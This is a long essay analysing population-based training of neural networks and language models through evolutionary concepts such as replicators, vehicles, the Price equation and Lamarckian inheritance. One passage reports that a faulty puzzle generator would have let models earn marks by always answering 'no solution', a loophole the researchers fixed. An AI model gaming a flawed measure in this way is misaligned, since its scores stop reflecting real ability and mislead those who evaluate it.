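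In *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020), a fresh model that used the final data augmentation settings throughout training did much worse than both the original population and an ordinary baseline. These settings controlled how the software changed training examples so that a network would learn from more varied material.

Those tests are somewhat biased against hyperparameters, because settings that suit the end of training may be wrong for the beginning. Xu and colleagues' combined configuration may also be one that no member ever used. A fairer test replays the whole schedule, giving a fresh network each setting at the point in training when the successful model used it.

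In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) took the best hyperparameter schedule from each of eight runs and used it to train a single new network from different random starting weights. On three image classification tasks, the new networks did as well as the best of the original populations. Accuracy was 73.4% against 73.0% on CIFAR-100, 93.0% against 92.8% on CIFAR-10, and 95.0% for both on Fashion-MNIST. For these tasks, the schedule was enough to match the search's result without the weights that selection had favoured.

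The result was different on Humanoid, where an agent learns to control a simulated human body by trial and error. The average score fell by 25%, from 9,272 in the original runs to 6,939 in the replays, and the middle half of the replays ranged from 4,372 to 8,887. The score also fell by 25%, from 8,241 to 6,197, when Chebykin and colleagues replayed the best schedules from ASHA, a search method that stops weak runs early and never copies weights from one model to another. Much of the loss may therefore come from choosing the best of several runs, whose scores are partly due to luck that a replay does not repeat, rather than from losing the copied weights.

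Chebykin and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights a model keeps. Their method restarts the population when progress stalls. At each restart, half the models get new random weights. For the others, the software multiplies every old weight by 0.2 and adds a little random noise. Keeping the old weights exactly or discarding them completely gave substantially worse results across four tasks. A stalled population seems to do best when some models inherit their old weights in altered form.

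Selection can also favour hyperparameters that are bad in the long run. Lowering the learning rate usually raises a network's score at once, but the best hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Population-based training compares current scores, so it tends to copy models whose learning rates have already fallen. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, a network trained on ImageNet, a large image classification task, averaged 71.7% accuracy with the schedules that standard population-based training had found for the task, and reached 76.6% with a hand-tuned schedule.

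A learning rate can also fall without selection. The 2017 algorithm multiplies hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2, so one step down and one step up leave a hyperparameter at 96% of its starting value, and ten of each leave it about a third lower. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* used factors of 0.8 and 1.25, which cancel exactly, and learning rates in the standard method still collapsed on Humanoid. This is better evidence that selection acts on hyperparameters.

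### How fast a set of hyperparameters breaks up

By Dawkins's criterion, a replicator is as large as whatever stays together through repeated copying. In Population-Based Post-Training, the trained weights and optimizer state stay together, like an asexual organism's genome. Each hyperparameter is equally likely to come from the donor or the recipient, so the hyperparameters behave more like genes in a sexual species.

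In the Enigmata experiments, the software could change 20 settings, not counting 35 others that control how often each type of puzzle appears. A recipient has a (1/2)^20 chance, or about one in a million, of getting all 20 from the donor. With mutation included, each of the donor's settings arrives unchanged with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a group of *k* settings with a probability of 0.4^*k*. That is 16% for a pair, about 1% for a group of five and one in 91 million for all 20. The main eight-member run had 82 replacements, so even if every donor had a particular group of five, it would arrive intact less than once on average.

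Hyperparameters separate from one another as if each were on its own chromosome. The learning rate is just as likely to separate from the batch size as from any other setting, whereas neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to stay together.

This calculation assumes that the two models differ in every setting, but often most of their settings are the same. All eight members start from one configuration, and the software then mutates five of them. Each of the 20 settings has a one in five chance of changing, so a mutated member differs from an unmutated one in about four. The chance that the recipient gets all four of the donor's differing values is then one in sixteen, before any new mutations. Similarly, sex between two nearly identical parents breaks up few combinations of genes.

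Mixing also weakens selection on each hyperparameter. Suppose the donor has a useful value that the recipient lacks. If the software copied everything from the donor, each replacement would add one more model with that value. If the recipient has an equal chance of keeping its own value, a replacement adds such a model only half the time. Selection on a single hyperparameter is therefore about half as strong as selection on the weights, which always come from the donor. But mixing can also separate a good value of one hyperparameter from a bad value of another.

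So by the size criterion, one algorithm has two kinds of replicator, the full set of trained weights and a single hyperparameter setting or very small group of settings. In the 2017 algorithm, where all the hyperparameters are copied with the weights, the natural replicator is the whole package. Even there, random changes prevent the hyperparameters from being copied exactly, although the new values stay close to the old ones.

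Xu and colleagues let each model switch between two training objectives, GSPO and RLOO. Under RLOO, the settings for the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the limits on each update have no effect, but the software still stores and copies them. They are passive replicators in Dawkins's sense until a mutation switches the model back to GSPO and makes them active. Six of the eight models in the full run from the poor start ended with RLOO, so selection may have had little influence on the final values of these settings.

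### Whether the replicator is a pattern of weights

Ben Turtel's *Darwin's LLMs* argues that the replicator "isn't the whole model" but the specific traits and patterns of weights that make the model more likely to be copied. In this account, the model is a vehicle, and patterns of weights have the role that Dawkins gave to genes. Turtel discusses all the ways in which developers choose, copy and modify language models, not only population-based training.

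A pattern of weights is copied whenever the whole network is, so it is a replicator by Dawkins's broad definition, as is every other part of the network, down to a single weight. The claim that the whole model is not a replicator is harder to defend. Genes in a sexual species can move from one combination to another, which is why Dawkins could follow them separately. In population-based training, a pattern of weights is copied to the next model only along with all the other weights.

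In the earlier example with four models, A scored 80 and replaced D. Suppose A contains one pattern that adds 15 points to its score and another that subtracts 5. After the replacement, two of the four models contain both patterns. If selection continued without further training, all four models would soon contain both, and the harmful pattern would have spread as fast as the useful one.

Biologists use the term hitchhiking when a useless or harmful variant becomes common because it is attached to a useful one. In a sexual species, recombination eventually produces some individuals with only the useful variant, and selection can then favour them. An algorithm that copies weights whole can't separate the two in this way. A harmful pattern in the weights can disappear through further training, or if someone builds a new model from parts of several others, but not through copying alone.

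Hyperparameters can hitchhike on weights in the same way. A model may score well because its weights are good, and then spread a learning rate that will hold back its descendants. To guard against this, *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* divides the population into four groups that make copying decisions at different intervals. When a slow group takes a model from a faster one, it imports only the weights and replaces the model's short-sighted hyperparameters with those of its own best model. A variant that always copied the hyperparameters with the weights performed worse both during training and at the end.

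The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* an object from selection *for* a property, and hitchhiking shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects for smallness, but the balls that pass through are green. Similarly, the exploit step may select for a pattern that helps a model score well, but it copies whole sets of weights. In such a case, Turtel's claim is right about what selection is for but gives the pattern the wrong role.

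Turtel could answer that the useful pattern in A is still the beneficiary in Dawkins's sense, because it raises the score, which leads to copying and so makes the pattern more common. The harmful pattern also becomes more common, but it does nothing to cause this. The idea of a beneficiary therefore distinguishes the two patterns, which counting copies cannot do.

This is a reasonable defence of the importance of patterns, but it concerns Lloyd's question about who benefits, whereas Turtel's claim was about what replicates. It is also hard to test. Someone would have to remove a pattern from a copy of the network and compare the scores to find out whether the pattern is useful or is merely copied along with others that are. The result would be clear only if the pattern had much the same effect whatever the other weights were. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so a pattern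 that helps in A may do nothing in B, where the earlier layers send it different inputs.

Turtel's view would be stronger if traits lasted longer than whole weight sets. Training starts to change a copied network at once, and a useful pattern might survive while most of the other weights change. The pattern would then outlast the original weight set, although it could still be copied only as part of a whole network.

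### Parts that spread together

Another argument is that a network's many parts could still form one unit of selection. In *Fruit of Preterition*, charlesr-w considers how separate replicators can become a single individual in evolution. Suppose organisms live in isolated patches. Those that exploit their neighbours do well within a patch, but patches full of cooperators do better overall. Cooperators may then evolve ways to keep exploiters out, punish new ones that arise by mutation, and suppress competition among themselves. If they also come to reproduce only together, selection starts to act on whole patches, and the organisms inside become something like the patch's genome.

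The software copies all the parts of a neural network together from the start, so no part can gain by leaving more copies than the rest. In Jaderberg and colleagues' work on image generation, for example, each member of the population had two networks, a generator that made images and a discriminator that tried to tell them from real ones. The two were trained against each other. The fitness score measured only the quality of the generator's images, but the exploit step copied the weights of both networks. A discriminator could therefore spread only if it was paired with a good generator, and it had helped to train that generator by catching its mistakes.

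Joint copying also lets selection act on parts whose effects would be too small for it to act on if they were copied alone. charlesr-w cites a standard result from population genetics that selection can reliably act on a relative fitness difference *s* only if *s* times the effective population size is at least about 1. In a population of eight, *s* would have to be at least 12.5%, and in a population of 80, about 1.25%. These figures are only a rough guide for population-based training. The formula assumes that chance affects how many offspring each organism has, whereas the exploit step usually compares scores directly. But scores are noisy too, and small populations give selection few chances to average out the noise.

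Population-Based Post-Training does not replace any model within 2% of the best score. A pattern that lowers a model's score by one point out of 60 will not get the model replaced unless it has other weaknesses. A pattern that adds half a point also makes little difference alone, but a model with twenty such patterns could be ten points ahead. Selection can clearly favour that model, although it could not have picked out any of the twenty patterns separately. This is a good reason to treat the whole weight set as the unit that selection favours, at least when copying keeps it whole.

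The same minimum difference protects slightly harmful parts. charlesr-w argues that these can be useful to a lineage in the long run, because they are a source of variety for later selection. charlesr-w presents this as possible in principle, and the essay's application to neural networks is so far an analogy, with the mathematics still to come. The analogy is weakest on competition between parts. Parts of a network cannot compete to be copied, so they could compete only during training, through the changes that gradient descent makes to each.

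## How training between copies changes what is inherited

A copy starts out identical to its donor, but gradient descent then changes almost every weight at each training step. Borghi and colleagues put the usual interval between copies at about ten thousand steps, so by the time the algorithm next copies the model, few, if any, of its weights still have the values it received. A gene, by contrast, usually gets through a whole lifetime with its sequence unchanged. Of the three properties that Dawkins looked for in a replicator, weight sets have near-perfect copying fidelity and can have high fecundity, but outside storage they have almost no longevity.

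### Williams' test for weights and hyperparameters

Williams required that selection act several times faster than the information changes by itself, and Frank (2011) expresses this requirement as a ratio in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. He splits the change in any average quantity into a part due to selection, Δ*S*, and a part due to imperfect transmission, Δ*τ*. When the two have opposite signs, he defines *R* = log(−Δ*S*/Δ*τ*), which is zero when selection and imperfect transmission balance and well above zero when selection dominates.

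Suppose again that A replaces D among the four models, and measure the share of models that hold exactly A's weights. Copying raises this share from one quarter to one half. Training then changes the weights of both A and its copy, so the share falls to zero. Δ*S* is therefore +1/4 and Δ*τ* is −1/2, and A's exact weights fail the test. They would fail even under stronger selection. If A replaced all three other models, the share would rise by three quarters to one, and training would still bring it down to zero.

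Hyperparameters do better, because training doesn't change them; only the algorithm does. But in the 2017 algorithm, the explore step alters every recipient's settings. If only A has a learning rate of 0.001, copying raises that value's share from one quarter to one half, and the explore step returns it to one quarter. Selection and decay balance exactly, so the value survives in A but never spreads. In Population-Based Post-Training, a replaced model has an even chance of inheriting each setting, and each setting has a one in five chance of mutating. On average, each replacement adds half a copy of a value through inheritance and loses a tenth of one through mutation. Selection is therefore five times as strong as mutation, which fits Williams' "several". This calculation leaves out the mutations that lagging models undergo without being replaced.

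These results depend on counting only identical numbers as copies. A learning rate of 0.0008 has nearly the same effect as one of 0.001. If we count every learning rate within a factor of two of 0.001 as the same, a model needs at least four changes in the same direction to leave the range, and the 2017 algorithm passes Williams' test easily. We could also describe weights coarsely, for instance by whether the network can find its way through a maze, and that ability may well survive ten thousand more steps of training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that whether two things count as copies depends on how finely one describes them, and that without a principled way to choose the description, calling replication fundamental becomes arbitrary. Williams' test doesn't provide that choice, but it shows whether a described property lasts long enough for selection to act on it.

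Frank points out that a lineage's information decays more when it is copied more times between rounds of selection. In several animal species, for example, males seem to have a higher mutation rate than females, probably because sperm cells come from more cell divisions. Similarly, more gradient steps between copies should weaken selection's effect on any property that training can alter.

The ratio can also change during a single process. Suppose a harmful mutation lowers reproduction by 1% and arises in one of every 100,000 copies. When half the population carries it, selection against it is 500 times as strong as mutation. By the time its frequency has fallen to one in a thousand, the two are equal and it stops declining. In population-based training, copying makes the models more alike, which leaves selection with smaller differences to act on, while training continues to change the weights.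 A property that passes Williams' test early in a run could therefore fail it later.

### Inheriting what a model has learned

In the early nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that animals pass on changes they acquire during life, so that a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked young. Near the end of the century, August Weismann argued that such changes cannot be inherited because the cells that become eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, and changes to the body do not reach them. In 1958, Francis Crick proposed a similar molecular barrier, the "central dogma", which holds that a cell can use a DNA sequence to make a protein but cannot use a protein to rewrite the DNA.

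Population-based training has no such barrier, because training changes the same weights that the exploit step copies. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) say in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* that population-based training closely resembles Lamarckian evolution, except that it passes on the learned weights without mutating them.

Training between copies makes inheritance Lamarckian in a fairly strong sense. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that can turn its proteins back into DNA, so that a change to either could reach its offspring. He notes that even this need not be strongly Lamarckian, since the changes might still be undirected. Gradient descent directs changes toward lower training error. But training error is different from the fitness score that selection uses, so an acquired change can still lower that score.

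The alternative is to let models learn but discard what they have learned before the next generation. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even without Lamarckian inheritance. If animals differ genetically in how well they learn something useful, the better learners leave more offspring, and later generations may be born with more of the skill. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the first computer demonstration in 1987. Their organisms had 20 genes, each right, wrong or left open for the organism to set by random guessing, and only the combination with all 20 right was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 right genes did no better than one with none. With guessing, an organism with no wrong genes was likely to find the combination sooner if it had fewer open ones, so selection could favor right genes before any organism was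 born with all 20.

Researchers still dispute how general this result is. Fernando and colleagues describe a later analysis which found that learning gave no advantage if the comparison population began with half its genes right and half wrong. With Hinton and Nowlan's original proportions (a quarter right, a quarter wrong and half open), learning was significantly faster.

Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in populations of 500 networks, each controlling a simulated cheetah. A lifetime consisted of ten episodes. In the Baldwinian version, the weights returned to their inherited values at the start of each episode and before reproduction. In the Lamarckian version, learning carried over from episode to episode and then to the offspring. When the task was to match a target speed that rose a little each time, the Lamarckian population did better. When the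 required direction switched between forward and backward, the Baldwinian population did clearly better, and the Lamarckian networks learned only to run backward. The second result comes from two runs of each kind. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance, because the Lamarckian networks kept their learning within a lifetime as well as between generations.

The kind of inheritance also changed which hyperparameters selection favoured. On the task with changing directions, learning rates rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 in the Baldwinian runs and fell to 0.00001 in the Lamarckian runs. A network that learns from scratch in every episode needs to learn fast, whereas large changes to inherited trained weights may do more harm than good. This could be part of the reason learning rates tend to collapse in population-based training.

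Other comparisons show no general winner. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, a 2026 paper on evolving small control networks, found comparable performance whether or not offspring inherited learned weights, and kept the Lamarckian version because it was simpler. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) compared the two methods on graph problems, without neural networks. One problem was to find the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected. On large random graphs, the Baldwinian method found sets of 42.1 points on average and the Lamarckian method 37.8. The two methods performed almost equally on a second problem, which was to divide a graph in two so as to cut as many links as possible. They report that earlier studies found Lamarckian evolution faster on easy problems but more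 likely to get stuck on hard ones.

Discarding learned weights each generation restores Weismann's separation of germ line and body. The initial weights and hyperparameters are the germ line, and the trained network is the body. Population-based training copies the learned weights instead, which saves the time needed to relearn everything, but means that what is inherited changes as the model learns.

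### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that can separate the effects of selection and training on a population. The change in the population's average trait equals the association between a parent's trait and its number of offspring, plus the average difference in that trait between offspring and parent, counting each parent once per offspring.

To derive it, let *zᵢ* be the score of model *i* before the round, and let *wᵢ* be the number of models descended from it afterwards, divided by the average number per model. Let *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ* be the average score of those descendants. Write E for an average over the original models. The new population's average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), leaves

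change in average = [E(*wz*) − E(*z*)] + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Since *w* averages 1 by definition, the part in square brackets equals E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*. So

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The first term is selection and the second is transmission. In the four-model example, suppose all four models train after A replaces D. The two copies of A gain 2 and 6 points, and B and C gain 4 each.

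| Original model | Score | Copies after the round | Average gain of descendants | Descendants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 4 | 82, 86 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 4 | 74 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| D | 50 | 0 | none | none |

The selection term is (2 × 80 + 70 + 60)/4 − 65 = 7.5. The transmission term is (2 × 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. The average rises by 11.5, from 65 to 76.5. The equation uses only the average gain of A's descendants, so it does not distinguish the copy that reached 82 from the one that reached 86. That difference matters in the next round, when 86 will be the top score.

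The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two populations linked by descent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, says that it defines selection and does not predict what selection will do. Critics have called it a tautology and compared it to a footballer's advice to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that advice. In population-based training, the equation can divide a measured gain into parts, but forecasting the next round also requires a separate account of how training works.

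The Price equation also doesn't identify the unit of selection. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the index *i* can label genes, whole organisms, groups or anything else. Suppose A and B began with one learning rate and C and D with another, and let *i* label the learning rates. The first pair averages 75 and leaves three descendants, and the second averages 55 and leaves one. Selection between learning rates now accounts for 5 points and transmission for 6.5. The total is still 11.5, but 2.5 points have moved from selection to transmission because differences in success within each pair no longer count as selection. Both calculations are correct, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either label.

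The selection term can be large even when copying has made no difference. Suppose training brings every model to 84 no matter where it starts. The average would reach 84 with or without copying, but the selection term would still be 7.5 points and the transmission term 11.5. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another form of the equation, which replaces the parent's trait in the covariance with the offspring's. If we give D the 84 it would have reached, the selection term becomes zero and the transmission term becomes 19. This version comes closer to measuring what copying achieved, but it requires a score for a model that no longer exists.

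### When weights settle faster than selection acts

Borghi and colleagues work out what happens when training really does erase the starting point. They replace the individual models with a density, *f*(*t*, *θ*, *h*), which gives the proportion of the population that has weights near *θ* and hyperparameters near *h* at time *t*. Two operators change it:

∂*f*/∂*t* = *T*[*f*] + *E*[*f*].

The training operator, *T*, acts only on the weights. It moves them downhill on the training error and spreads them out a little, because gradient descent on random batches is noisy. The evolution operator, *E*, multiplies the density of models at each point by e^*F*, where *F* is fitness, and rescales the result to keep the total constant. It then blurs the density slightly across the hyperparameters to represent mutation, and subtracts the old density to represent the overwritten models.

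They then speed up training relative to copying, by dividing *T* by a small number *ε* and letting *ε* approach zero. For each setting *h*, the weights settle into a fixed distribution before the next copy. With the simplest kind of noise, this distribution is proportional to e^(−*βL*), where *L* is the training error and a larger *β* means less noise. It depends on *h* but not on which weights the model received. Only the density of hyperparameters, *ρ*(*t*, *h*), still evolves, by the same cycle of weighting and blurring, with an averaged fitness in place of *F*:

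*F̄*(*h*) = log of the average of e^*F* over the settled weights.

This average favours settings with variable results, because the occasional very good model is copied enough to make up for the bad ones. If a setting gives fitness 0 half the time and 2 the other half, *F̄* is about 1.43, compared with exactly 1 for a setting that always gives 1.

When training between copies is long enough to erase the effects of the copied weights, the hyperparameters are clearly the replicators. The algorithm still copies the weights, but they are like a body that each generation grows again from its hyperparameters. The result matches Weismann's separation of germ line and body, although nobody designed it into the algorithm.

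The mathematical results depend on fairly strong assumptions. Borghi and colleagues prove that a finite population approaches the density equation as the number of models grows without bound and updates become continuous. Their proof covers plain gradient descent with constant, uniform noise, and assumes that error and fitness change at limited rates and that fitness is bounded above and below. For the limit of fast training, they assume that the weights reach their settled distribution. They also prove that the average hyperparameters move toward the best ones if there is a single best setting, the initial population covers it and selection is strong enough. In simulations with 20, 50 and 100 training steps between copies, the hyperparameters followed the limiting equation more closely as the number of steps grew.

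A real run falls outside the limit if its weights still carry traces of their starting point when the next copy is made. Whether ten thousand steps between copies is enough depends on how long those traces take to fade. A large network that is still improving after many rounds of copying has evidently not settled. Borghi and colleagues note that gradient descent can keep drifting slowly among equally good solutions, and that a more accurate model would have to include this drift. Real populations are also small, often between 8 and 80 models.

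The logic-puzzle runs of Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because copying helped even among models with identical hyperparameters. In the fast-training limit, selection would have nothing left to change in such a population. The theory therefore describes one extreme well, but at least some real runs, including those where copying weights is most useful, are not close to it.

In one of Borghi and colleagues' simulations, training and selection also worked against each other. With 100 models and copying every 50 steps, the typical fitness jumped at each round of copying and then sank until the next. Mutation had shifted the hyperparameters, so training moved the weights toward slightly wrong targets, which lowered both the training error and the fitness. Here the transmission term is negative, and Frank's ratio applies to fitness itself. In the four-model example, the selection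 and transmission terms are both positive, so there is no decay for selection to overcome.

### Whether exact replication was needed

An exact set of weights disappears after one training step, while a hyperparameter can pass unchanged through many rounds. If selection needs something that persists, as Dawkins holds, this suggests that weights are poor replicators and hyperparameters are better candidates. That would be right in the fast-training limit, but in the logic-puzzle runs it would leave most of the improvement without a replicator to explain it.

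The other conclusion is that selection never required exact replication. On Lewontin's account, offspring need only resemble their parents. In the four-model example, the descendants of A, B and C average 84, 74 and 64. These averages are ten points apart, as the parents' scores were, so the heritability of the score is 1, although no descendant has its parent's weights or score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case in which a parent of size 1 has four offspring, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. None is a replica, but their average size equals the parent's, and heritability across the population is again 1.

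A defender of replicators can answer that this is not pure selection. In the encyclopedia's account of this reply, some other process introduces any difference between parents and offspring, and replication shows what selection would do alone. The Price equation makes the same separation, with 7.5 points for selection and 4 for everything else. This is a reasonable description of the process, but it does not show that the process requires exact copies.

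In *Replication without replicators*, Nanay takes a position between the two. He defends the view that selection consists of replication and interaction, but argues that replication copies a property, not an entity. A network's skill at recognising pedestrians could then be replicated through a long series of changing weight sets. This fits population-based training well if someone specifies the property and checks that it lasts. Otherwise, any two trained networks can too easily be described as copies.

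The second conclusion seems better supported. Weight sets are exact replicators when they are copied and while they are in storage. Over a whole run, a model inherits a starting point, and how much of it remains at the next copy depends on the training in between. Two networks that train on the same puzzles will probably become somewhat alike even if neither descends from the other, so resemblance alone doesn't show inheritance. A better test is whether a model resembles its ancestor more than it resembles unrelated models that have had the same training.

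## What is evaluated: the model as a vehicle

A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. To score a language model, Population-Based Post-Training loads its weights onto graphics processors, gives it a prompt and text-generation settings, and has it attempt a set of tasks. Whether the weights are copied then depends on how well the model did. The weights may be replicators, but the vehicle, in Dawkins's terms, or the interactor, in Hull's, has to be something that runs.

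### Stored, running and scored

The stored weights are a file on a disk. The running model is that file loaded into memory along with everything else that affects its behaviour, such as the prompt, the rules for choosing words, the limit on answer length and any tools it can use. An episode is one attempt at one task by a running model. In AppWorld, an episode can include up to 50 rounds of writing Python code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Spotify. The episode succeeds only if the response and the final state of the apps pass every check.

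The running model is a better candidate for the interactor than an episode, which is too brief. A member's fitness on AppWorld is its success rate over 110 episodes, two on each of 55 tasks, and no single episode decides whether the software copies it. The running model takes part in all 110. Similarly, in a herd of deer, the interactor is the animal rather than a single chase by a predator.

The interactor is hard to separate physically from its environment, though. All the members share one base model, and each adds its own adapter. On Gaia2, a set of personal-assistant tasks, Xu and colleagues also use the base model without an adapter to judge whether a member has done its task properly, and they run this judge on the member's own servers. The same base weights are therefore part of the interactor while it works and part of its environment while the result is judged, so the boundary between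 the two depends on what the weights are doing rather than where they are stored.

One member can also have two running models at once. The first produces the practice answers that the member learns from. The second runs in a separate process with different settings and attempts the validation tasks, which are not used for learning and alone determine fitness and therefore copying. Training doesn't wait for the score, so if a low score leads to a replacement, the weights the software discards may be newer than the ones it scored.

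### The evaluation temperature

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.6 gives the first word a 66% chance, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 98%.

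Members in Population-Based Post-Training always produce their practice answers at a temperature of 1, but each has its own evaluation temperature, which is heritable and can mutate like the other hyperparameters. The evaluation temperature affects a member's score, and therefore copying, but not that member's training. A new evaluation temperature can change the next score without further training, which a new learning rate cannot do.

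In the logic-puzzle run from a poor starting configuration, the median evaluation temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.0574, close to the permitted minimum of 0.05. Mutation alone would probably have left the median near 0.1 or raised it, because it was equally likely to raise or lower the temperature, and the permitted range of 0.05 to 0.75 left more room above the starting value than below it. But this was one run of eight related models, and a low temperature could have spread because it was copied along with good weights. The drop also made little difference to behaviour in many cases. The word with a 60% chance at a temperature of 1 has a 98.3% chance at 0.1 and a 99.9% chance at 0.0574.

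A better test is to keep the temperature fixed. Xu and colleagues fixed it at its starting value of 0.6 on Nemotron and let the other hyperparameters vary as usual. On AppWorld, they fixed both the temperature, at 0.1, and the limit on the length of each message.

| Average test score (%) | Independent training | Full method | Evaluation settings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 49.28 | 60.57 | 58.60 |
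| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 84.73 | 82.77 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83 | 63.18 | 60.33 |

Holding the temperature fixed lowered the score on Nemotron by about 2 points. But the two runs of the full method on Nemotron differed by 0.8 points, so the true drop might be nearer 1 point than 2. The AppWorld results also suggest a drop, but they are harder to interpret because the message limit affects training as well as evaluation. In all three cases, the population still clearly outperformed independent models, so most of its advantage did not come from these settings.

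The points may have been lost because the same weights give better answers at a lower temperature, or because a variable temperature led the software to copy different weights. Scoring the full run's final weights again at a temperature of 0.6 could separate these effects.

When members run at different temperatures, selection can copy the worse weights. Suppose member 1 would score 58 at a temperature of 0.6 and 61 at 0.3, while member 2 would score 60 at 0.6 and 63 at 0.3. Member 2 has the better weights at either temperature, but if member 1 runs at 0.3 and member 2 at 0.6, member 1 leads by 61 to 60. Selection acts on the combination of weights and settings, which is a good reason to regard the running model, rather than the weights alone, as the interactor.

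The improvement is still real, because the test tasks were separate from the ones that guided copying. Each member attempted the test tasks at its own temperature, so anyone who runs the final model at that temperature gets the whole benefit. Running the weights at another temperature keeps whatever part of the benefit is in the weights.

Selection favours whatever does well on the measure, even if the measure is faulty. In one family of logic puzzles, models had to solve sliding-tile boards, but a mistake in the program that generated them had made 3,070 of the 6,024 boards impossible. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks without solving anything. Xu and colleagues fixed this before their main experiments; otherwise, both training and copying could have rewarded that answer. Engineers on the Waymo project had a similar concern. Chen reports that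 they first had to build an evaluation realistic enough to show whether a network would do better on the road. They used one set of examples for training, another for the competition between networks, and a third, which the networks had never encountered, to check the winner.

### How lucky models get copied

A score is also based on a small sample of what a model can do. Each validation score for the logic puzzles came from two attempts at each of 229 puzzles. If a model's true success rate is 75%, that score has a standard error of up to 2 points. On AppWorld, which used 110 episodes, the standard error is nearly 4 points at a success rate of 80%.

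Suppose eight equally good models have a true success rate of 75%, and their scores have a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 77.8% and the lowest 72.2%, purely by chance. The replacement threshold is 5% of the best score, or 3.9 points, so a typical gap of 5.7 points is enough for the software to overwrite one model with a copy of another that is no better. This does not directly lower the models' average quality, but it reduces their variety.

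Noise also lowers the heritability of the score, even when the software copies every weight exactly. Suppose the true differences between models and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 2 points. Half the variance in scores then comes from error, so heritability is one half. If a model scores 4 points above average, we should expect it to be only 2 points better than average. We should expect its copy to score 2 points above average too, because copying the weights doesn't reproduce the error in the original's score.

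Keeping old records makes this problem worse in one respect. The software scored each logic-puzzle model roughly every 0.4 hours for 66 hours, producing about 1,300 scores across the population. Chance alone should put one or two of these at least three standard errors too high. The software can use a stored record as a donor without scoring it again, so a lucky score can keep a model eligible for copying long after an unlucky score would have stopped having any effect.

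The cautious replacement rule and the random choice of donor limit the damage. *PopuLoRA* rates models with TrueSkill, which gives each one an estimated skill *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*, and ranks them by *μ* − *kσ*, where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1, a model rated 28 with an uncertainty of 5 scores 23, and ranks below a model rated 26 with an uncertainty of 1, which scores 25. This makes it harder for a model to get ahead on a few lucky results, but it can also eliminate a good model that has not yet played enough.

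### Scores that depend on other models

A model's score can also depend on the rest of the population. Waymo's engineers tried "fitness sharing", which gives a network an advantage if it differs from the others. Under such a rule, copying a network reduces the original's advantage by making it less unusual, even though the original has not changed.

In competitive games, a model's environment consists mostly of other models. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team that captures more flags wins. For each game, the software draws teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population.

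The copying rule compares single agents, although a team wins or loses as a whole and so looks like the interactor. The software treats a team's rating as the sum of its players' ratings. If one team's total is *d* points higher than the other's, its estimated chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The copying rule compares a hypothetical team of two copies of one agent with a hypothetical team of two copies of another. If the first agent's rating is 50 points higher, its team is 100 points ahead and should win about 64% of the time.

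This calculation doesn't account for how well particular agents work together. Suppose one agent only attacks and another only defends. They might be excellent together, while two attackers would leave their own flag unguarded. If the two agents have equal ratings, the formula predicts that a pair of attackers will do as well as the mixed pair. The training process also has no way to copy the mixed pair as a unit. The agents changed teammates constantly, and they could cooperate with people they had never played with. Selection probably favoured an agent's skill with many different partners, which makes the agent the interactor and its teammates part of the environment.

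The agents also inherited internal rewards, which set how much each of 13 kinds of game event counted in training. These rewards affect the score mainly by changing what the agent learns, and so its later weights. The evaluation temperature is also heritable, but it is part of how the scored model runs.

AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II at Grandmaster level in 2019, kept many of its training opponents frozen. In an earlier version, new competitors branched off from existing ones, which then stopped learning (DeepMind, 2019). In the later version, twelve learning agents periodically added frozen copies of themselves to a league, creating almost 900 players in 44 days (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Three of the twelve were main agents. The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses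 in the main agents or the whole league and could restart from a network trained on human games after adding a copy.

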